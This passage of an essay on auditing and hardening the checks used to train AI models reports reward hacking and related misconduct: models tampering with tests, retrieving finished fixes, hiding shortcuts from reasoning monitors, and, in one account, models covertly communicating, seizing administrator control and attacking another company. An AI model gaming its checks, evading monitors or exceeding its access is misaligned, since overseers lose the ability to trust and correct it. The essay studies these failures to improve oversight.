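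Randomly auditing 33% of passing outputs was not enough, as the inequality predicts. Exploits rose to between 36% and 56% of outputs by the last ten of 40 training steps. Random audits of 28% of passing outputs also failed in a second environment, an arithmetic game with the same threshold, where exploits reached 50%.

A heavier penalty, with a reward of −11.5 for a caught exploit, lowers the threshold to 20%, but random audits of 40% did not reliably suppress the exploit. This is probably because GRPO divides each score by the group's standard deviation, which limits the effect of any single penalty. In the arithmetic game, Li and colleagues removed that division and set the penalty so that the threshold was about 14%. Random audits of 28% then kept exploits below 1% in all three runs. The inequality is therefore a guide to average reward, but the training algorithm can weaken the effect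 of reward on learning.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* reaches a similar condition by a different route, finding that audits reduce accepted errors if their correction outweighs the pressure from the check's reward. In its experiment, a small model had to replace a string of digits, and the check covered only the last two. After ordinary training, the check accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With a correction based on audits of a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct. When Li and colleagues adapted that correction to their arithmetic game, it failed and exploits rose to 65%, though their version lacked the original method's guarantees.

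### What a model can lose

During training, L is the gap between the reward for an honest failure and the reward for a caught error. Many developers would give both the same score, which makes L zero. The inequality then requires inspecting every output and catching every error, and even that only removes the incentive to deviate. When Li and colleagues audited every passing LeetCode output and scored caught exploits as ordinary failures, exploits still made up 1% to 21% of outputs late in training, depending on the run. When they scored caught exploits at −2.5, exploits disappeared in all three runs.

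After deployment, an inspection has no effect on a selected defect unless someone corrects the output or retrains the model. It can deter a strategic deviation only if the model believes that inspections happen and prefers to avoid the result. A model that seeks its grader's approval may lose only the approval of one output, while a model protecting some other aim could lose much more if getting caught leads the developer to retrain or replace it. Nobody can yet measure g or L for such a model, so the developer can't calculate a safe q. The inequality is more useful for deciding what to improve, because below a certain detection rate, extra inspections achieve nothing until the check gets better.

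Deterrence also fails if a single deviation is valuable enough, for example if it would let the model disable the inspections and avoid any later penalty. The gain g is then much larger than the loss L, so g/(g + L) is close to 1, and the developer must inspect almost every output and detect almost every deviation. Sampling is better suited to small deviations that a model would have to repeat many times.

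Deterrence depends on the share of outputs that the model predicts the developer will inspect. If the model can detect the settings where inspections occur, q is effectively zero everywhere else. The developer should therefore draw the sample only after the outputs are final, which also keeps the two-stage estimate valid for the batch.

### Random and targeted sampling

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find errors. Suppose a second model flags 1,000 of the 9,589 accepted outputs as risky, and 60% of those are wrong, compared with 9% of the rest. Inspecting 300 flagged outputs would turn up about 180 errors, while inspecting 300 random ones would turn up about 43. But the flagged sample can't be used to estimate the error rate among the other 8,589 outputs, which contain more than half of the errors.

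The developer can get some of both benefits by sampling each group at a known rate. In a sample of 60 flagged outputs and 240 others, each flagged output represents about 17 outputs and each of the others about 36. Weighting the results accordingly gives an unbiased estimate of the share of outputs that are wrong, with an interval of about 3.5 points either way instead of 4. The sample would also contain about 58 errors instead of 43. If the flags didn't predict errors at all, the estimate would still be unbiased, but the interval would widen slightly.

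Some plans rely more heavily on judgement. *Acceptance sampling using judgmental and randomly selected samples* (Sego, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) describes a plan for buildings contaminated with a lethal agent. Experts pick the most dangerous places to test, and inspectors sample the rest at random. If every sample is clean, a Bayesian model gives the probability that a large share of the untested places is also safe. This conclusion depends on the assumed difference in risk between the two groups, so it can be too optimistic if the experts misjudge which places are most dangerous.

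When the aim is to change the model, targeted audits can work far better than random ones. Li and colleagues kept the penalty and 33% audit rate that had failed with random selection, but first audited the LeetCode problems on which the fewest attempts had passed. Exploits fell to almost zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Because fewer outputs then passed, this plan used about half as many audits as random selection.

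GRPO boosts a rare pass more than a common one, so catching an exploit on a problem that few attempts pass removes more of the reward for exploiting the grader.

Targeting also has limits. At an audit rate of 10%, this plan left exploits at 40% to 45% in two runs. The experiments covered only two environments, models of up to 4 billion parameters and 40 training steps. Li and colleagues also warn that if the stronger check has blind spots, training on its verdicts will push the model towards them. The developer would then need another held-out check to estimate the remaining errors.

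### Selective and adaptive auditing

Two recent methods give statistical guarantees for audits that are not simple random samples. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026), an AI makes a stream of decisions, each with a confidence score. An auditor reviews every decision that scores below a threshold and spot-checks the rest at random. The aim is to leave at most a chosen share of the AI's errors unreviewed.

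The threshold moves whenever the auditor finds an error. Suppose the target is to leave 10% of errors unreviewed and the spot-check rate is 5%. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 17 steps, because it probably represents about 20 errors among high-scoring decisions. An error found below the threshold lowers it by a tenth of a step. Over time these movements balance when 10% of the errors go unreviewed. A purely random audit would have to review 90% of all decisions to do as well.

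Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected unreviewed errors, as a share of all expected errors, differ from the target by at most

(1/step size + 1/spot-check rate) / expected number of errors

This guarantee holds for any data and any confidence scores, though poor scores mean more auditing. With a step size and spot-check rate of 0.05 each, the gap is at most 2.9 points if there are 1,374 errors. With only 40 errors, the guarantee gives no useful bound. For rare errors, a variant instead limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions. Auditing in large batches also weakens the guarantee.

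The method's main assumption is that the auditor is always right. If the auditor shares a blind spot with the deployed check, errors there count as correct decisions and never move the threshold. Gibbs and colleagues tested the approach on responses to harmful requests, using human labels as the auditor's verdicts and repeated votes from GPT-5.4 as the confidence score. Three versions of the method came close to the target on one benchmark. Two of the three slightly exceeded the target on a second benchmark, which included disguises designed to fool automated judges.

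*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different question, which is whether the system performs badly on some sizeable group of inputs. The auditor can choose which group to test next after seeing each result, and can stop at any time. Ordinary significance tests are unreliable under those conditions, so the method treats the audit as a series of bets.

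Suppose the system should be at least 80% accurate on every group that makes up 5% or more of inputs. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that accuracy on the chosen group is only 60%. Each error doubles the stake (0.4 ÷ 0.2), and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.75 (0.6 ÷ 0.8). Seven errors in 13 cases bring it to 22.8. If the system met the standard on every group, and the cases within each chosen group were drawn at random, the stake would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however the auditor chose the groups. The auditor can therefore conclude that at least one of these groups falls below 80%.

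In simulations, an auditor who already knew the weak group needed only about 15 to 25 cases. Zhou and colleagues also audited a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. Its accuracy averaged 88% but was as low as 58% in some categories. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given each case's category.

The adaptive audit can't estimate average accuracy because the auditor looks for difficult cases. A pass shows that the system is robust only if the auditor would eventually have found any weak group that existed. In the simulations, less capable auditors often passed systems that had one. For selected defects, an adaptive audit can help locate a blind spot, and a random sample of accepted outputs can then show how many errors get through it.

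### Matching the plan to the symptom

A developer who can't tell which kind of error dominates can still use the two-stage estimate, because it does not depend on why the errors passed. It takes more work than reusing an old detection rate and still requires a held-out check that can recognise the errors.

| Symptom | Error model | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| A held-out check finds about as many errors among passes as the old detection rate predicts | Random defects | Reuse the rate, and measure it again when the model, tasks or check change |
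| The pass rate rose during training, and a held-out check finds more errors among passes than predicted | Selected defects | Sample accepted outputs at random, apply the held-out check and use the two-stage estimate |
| The error rate changes with what the model believes about its grader | Strategic deviations | Improve detection, commit to unpredictable inspections and draw the sample after outputs are final |

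## Keeping a check useful after models are trained on it

The estimate for selected defects depends on a held-out check. Developers have good reasons to use that check in other ways, such as choosing the best of several models or adding its tests to the training check. Either use may improve the next model, but it makes the check a less reliable measure of that model.

### Keep one check out of training

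A held-out check can become less useful even if no model trains on it, because developers act on its results. Suppose a test has 300 yes-or-no questions, and a developer fills in 101 answer sheets at random. The developer sees only each sheet's score, typically a little over two points above or below 50%. The developer reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then combines all 101 sheets by taking the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet scores about 68% on this test but would still score about 50% on new questions.

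Developers who keep whichever model scores best do a milder version of this by accident. If 20 models are all 80% accurate and make independent errors, the best of them will score about 84% on a 300-question test.

In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy called the reusable holdout. Developers never see the held-out data and can only ask a program for scores. The program compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Developers can therefore request a great many scores, as long as few of them expose overfitting. Once the budget runs out, they need new held-out data.

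A held-out check protects against overfitting to the quirks of 300 particular questions, but not against a blind spot it shares with the training check.

Benjamin Recht and colleagues found in 2019 that years of reusing the same test sets had done less damage than many researchers feared. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections widely used to compare models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and by a larger margin. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test sets, some of the recent gains should have vanished on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

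Their result is reassuring about a check that people use to compare models, but it is less informative about one that supplies the reward in thousands of training steps. They also followed the original procedure for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could, so any systematic mistake in that procedure would affect both test sets.

Keeping a strong check in reserve means training on a weaker one, but this can have little effect on the model's performance. In Zhang's experiment, training on the stronger tests improved scores on unseen exercises by only 0.20 points.

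### Harden the training check

When an audit finds a blind spot, new tests can be added to cover it, but they lower the error rate only if they reject a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones. In the one-prompt example, strong training pressure left 14.3% of outputs wrong (10 wrong for every 60 correct). If new tests catch half of the missed errors and reject no correct answers, the error rate drops to 7.7% (5 wrong for every 60 correct). If they also reject half of the correct answers, it stays at 14.3% (5 wrong for every 30 correct).

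*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one way to find such tests. An AI agent read the instructions, code and tests for each bug-fixing task and flagged tasks whose tests did not match the request. Some tests checked something unrelated to the request, and others required the output to include the original programmer's typos. Training only on tasks that passed this filter improved results on two bug-fixing benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

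Developers can also block the actions an exploit depends on. The Qwen team trains coding models on real bugs from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and its history. That history can contain the finished fix, so the team removed the links and labels that led to it. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), agents later in training found other ways to get the fix, such as reconnecting the project to GitHub or downloading it again. Agents need the network to read documentation and install software, so instead of cutting it off, the team blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a download tool, and told the agent why. The team then read transcripts of the agent's work and found that these exploits had effectively stopped. The rule probably blocks some legitimate downloads too.

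Blocking one way to cheat leaves the others with a larger share of the reward that cheating can still earn. *The Verification Horizon* measured how often runs containing various shortcuts passed after the team had hardened the environment.

| Shortcut | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
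| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |

Suppose a developer repeatedly trained the model on its passing runs, and these pass rates stayed the same. After ten rounds, the share of runs in which the model tampers with expected results would fall from 3.7% to 0.3%, while the share in which it retrieves a finished solution would rise from 4.3% to 24%. The real effect could be smaller, since solutions may be easiest to find for tasks that the model could have solved anyway.

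Hardening a check works better when the model can also solve the task as intended. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast programs for graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the slow reference program it was supposed to replace. Such copies were probably the only outputs earning any reward, so training reinforced them strongly. The researchers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model. It still rewrote only the easy parts of some programs and left the computationally demanding parts unchanged, so the researchers gave zero reward to any output that called the standard library's operators. This rule is easy to enforce, but it would also reject a good program that called one for a sound reason.

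More detailed instructions can make an AI judge more reliable, but only up to a point. The Qwen team had a judge pick the best of up to four large programs and compared its choices with the results of real tests. The judge had been passing code it had not run, and it sometimes repaired a program before grading it. Over four versions of the instructions, the share of its choices that agreed with the tests rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth version, with longer lists of prohibitions, lowered that share to 59.6%.

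Changing what the judge looks at may help more. When the team trained models to build web pages, judges that worked from code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and the models learned to write more of it. A judge that clicked through the working page did not favor longer code.

### Penalise, discard or only record

When a monitor flags an exploit, the developer can penalise it, exclude the attempt from training, or record it without changing the reward. Researchers compared these options by training Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems, with three models for each setting. The grader ran a test function supplied by the model, a loophole that Li and colleagues also studied. The model tried the exploit in fewer than 0.1% of its outputs before training and used it in about 79% after 200 steps with no intervention.

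When the monitor was always right, penalizing flagged attempts kept exploits near zero, and discarding those attempts left exploits at 0.9%. Models trained either way solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

Penalizing flagged attempts worked better than discarding them when monitors were imperfect. One monitor was an AI judge whose verdicts during training were right only about half the time, although it caught roughly 85% to 95% of exploits. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave protection, but two of the three models learned the exploit when the researchers discarded flagged attempts. Discarding does not discourage related habits, such as writing a test function alongside a correct solution. It also leaves fewer attempts to learn from, so an exploit that slips through has more influence.

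On the other hand, penalties hurt the models' coding more. At the same monitor accuracy, penalised models solved about 2 percentage points fewer problems, probably because false alarms led to penalties for sound code.

A penalty can also be too small. In these experiments, a pass earned 3.5, while a wrong answer and a caught exploit each earned 0.5. If the monitor catches 90% of exploits, an exploit earns 0.8 on average (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5). That is more than a wrong answer earns, as the inspection inequality implies when getting caught carries no extra penalty. Because GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average, training reinforces the exploit on problems where that average is below 0.8. When exploits are rare, those are the problems the model solves less than about 10% of the time. One of the runs with a 90% accurate monitor failed this way.

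*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tests a different intervention. After GRPO has compared the group's scores, the intervention changes how strongly training reinforces an attempt. The best version cut Qwen3-4B's exploit rate from 79.0% to 18.1% and raised the model's LeetCode score from 11.5 to 20.1. The best penalties in the other experiments left far fewer exploits, though the results may not be directly comparable.

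Recording exploits without acting on them does not stop a model from learning them, but it keeps the monitor out of training. In the LeetCode runs where models learned exploits despite a monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one of these runs, the model's answers grew unusually long, and the AI judge was less accurate on long answers. Other models seemed to add misleading comments to their code. There were too few runs to show that the models had learned to evade their monitors.

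Leaving exploits in the reward can also cause misbehavior beyond the training tasks. Rogero describes Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat on training tasks became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this effect. In the LeetCode experiments, similar instructions gave only modest protection against the exploit itself, and results varied widely between runs.

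### When a penalty reached the written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, which is evidence a monitor relies on. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

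During training, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features of its solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. Meanwhile, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone who counted only those words would have thought the problem was shrinking.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so unmentioned shortcuts would have risen about fourfold, from 11 to 46.

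In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the fall. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and cites this run as an example of why.

Developers can still penalise shortcuts that show up in a model's actions or final output. Penalising an attempt because the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut is riskier, since the same attempt would not be penalised if the reasoning left the shortcut out. A monitor that reads reasoning is therefore a good candidate for the record-only option, even though some known exploits would then go unpunished.

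### Vary or conceal the check

A developer can also make a check harder to anticipate. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a game between an evaluator and a company that builds models. The evaluator wants models that are good at everything society needs but has tests for only some of it. If it publishes a fixed list of tests, the company's best strategy is to train for that list. The paper proves that no such list that leaves anything out can guarantee the best result for society.

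Suppose society cares equally about coding, translation and medical advice, but the evaluator has tests only for the first two. If a company training a model knows this, it has no incentive to improve medical advice. If the evaluator instead keeps its tests secret and scores each model on one of them at random, a company that thinks all three subjects are equally likely to be tested will train for all three, so the evaluator encourages progress on medical advice even though it cannot measure it.

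This depends on what the company believes. Truong and colleagues show that society's loss is at most

4 × B × (distance between the company's beliefs and society's priorities)

B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. The distance between the company's beliefs and society's priorities is 0 when they match and 1 when they have nothing in common. A company that correctly guesses that the evaluator has no medical tests will neglect medical advice, even though the tests are secret.

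Random selection makes scores less consistent. A model scored on one task may do well because it drew an easy one, and two models may face different tasks. Drawing more tasks reduces this noise but reveals more about what the evaluator tests. If a company starts with accurate beliefs about society's priorities and sees k tasks in each of t rounds, the bound on society's loss grows to

4 × B × kt / (kt + N)

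where N is the number of tasks that exist. The loss can never be more than B, so the bound stops being informative once the company has seen N/3 tasks.

Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, the evaluator has 100 of them in each round, and a model's scores on those 100 have a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Tasks drawn per round | Typical error in the score | Rounds before the guarantee lapses |
|---|---|---|
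| 1 | 15 points | 333 |
| 25 | 2.6 points | 13 |
| 100 | None | 3 |

A weekly leaderboard that drew 25 tasks would have a useful guarantee for about three months. The guarantee assumes the worst case, so companies may take longer to learn what the evaluator tests.

New questions of the same kind do not solve this problem, because the company is learning which subjects the evaluator favours. Truong and colleagues find that the evaluator must use outside feedback to keep adding kinds of tasks it had missed. The reusable holdout addresses a different problem, which is overfitting to a fixed set of data. Truong and colleagues note that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt adapted it for competition leaderboards, where this problem arises.

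Keeping a check secret changes what others believe about it, so secrecy can influence a company that chooses what to train on or a model that reasons about its grader. It does not remove the defects that training selects for, because a model trained against a secret check still receives the check's verdicts.

### Can checks keep pace?

The Qwen team has evidence that a check can keep up with a model if developers keep updating it. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, because people can't fully specify what they want and training widens the gap between the reward and what they want. The team therefore added a monitor that reads each agent's commands, downloads and edits, and penalises suspicious ways of finding the answer. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts, and the team updated the monitor to detect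 those that recurred.

| Average over three bug-fixing benchmarks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The overall pass rate fell, but ordinary engineering raised the share of passes without a flagged shortcut by half. However, the team used the same monitor to train the model and to measure the result. The table counts any shortcut the monitor doesn't recognise as an honest pass, so the team would need a monitor held out of training to show how many shortcuts remain.

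In a less encouraging case, Rogero recounts that OpenAI's models spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system during training, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in July 2026, then fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests.

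Repairs like this take human effort, while the optimisation they must withstand gets stronger with every generation of models. Developers can train AI graders to find exploits as quickly as models do, but the graders still depend on human judgment. Developers can use a grader to give a model as much feedback as they are willing to compute, but they have only a limited supply of human decisions for training the grader on what people want. Whether graders can keep up depends on how well they generalise from each decision. If judging work remains easier than producing it, a modest number of human decisions may be enough.

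Current training systems also fail for reasons that have little to do with this limit. Any competent AI judge would have recognised that attacking another company was wrong, but the training process did not use that judgment. Some tasks appear to have been impossible because necessary files were missing, so cheating was the only way to earn a reward.

One response is to treat training as a problem of institutional design and give the model a right of appeal. A model that believes its task is impossible could stop and submit evidence, such as proof that a file is missing, and its estimate of the probability that the appeal will succeed. A grader that uses little compute would decide the obvious cases and pass the rest to more capable graders and, if necessary, to a person.

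The agent's reward for the appeal would depend only on how accurately it estimated its chance of success. For example, the penalty could be the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that claimed 90% would receive a penalty of 0.01 if the appeal succeeded and 0.81 if it failed. If its true chance were 30%, its average penalty would be 0.57 for claiming 90% and 0.21 for claiming 30%, so exaggerating would reduce its reward. Developers would also need to include some tasks they know to be impossible and ask for estimates at random moments, so that an agent couldn't avoid the penalty by never appealing.

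The proposal is speculative, and an appeals process is itself a check that a model could learn to exploit. But it would reduce the pressure to cheat, and each successful appeal would show developers a fault in a task or grader that their own audits had missed.
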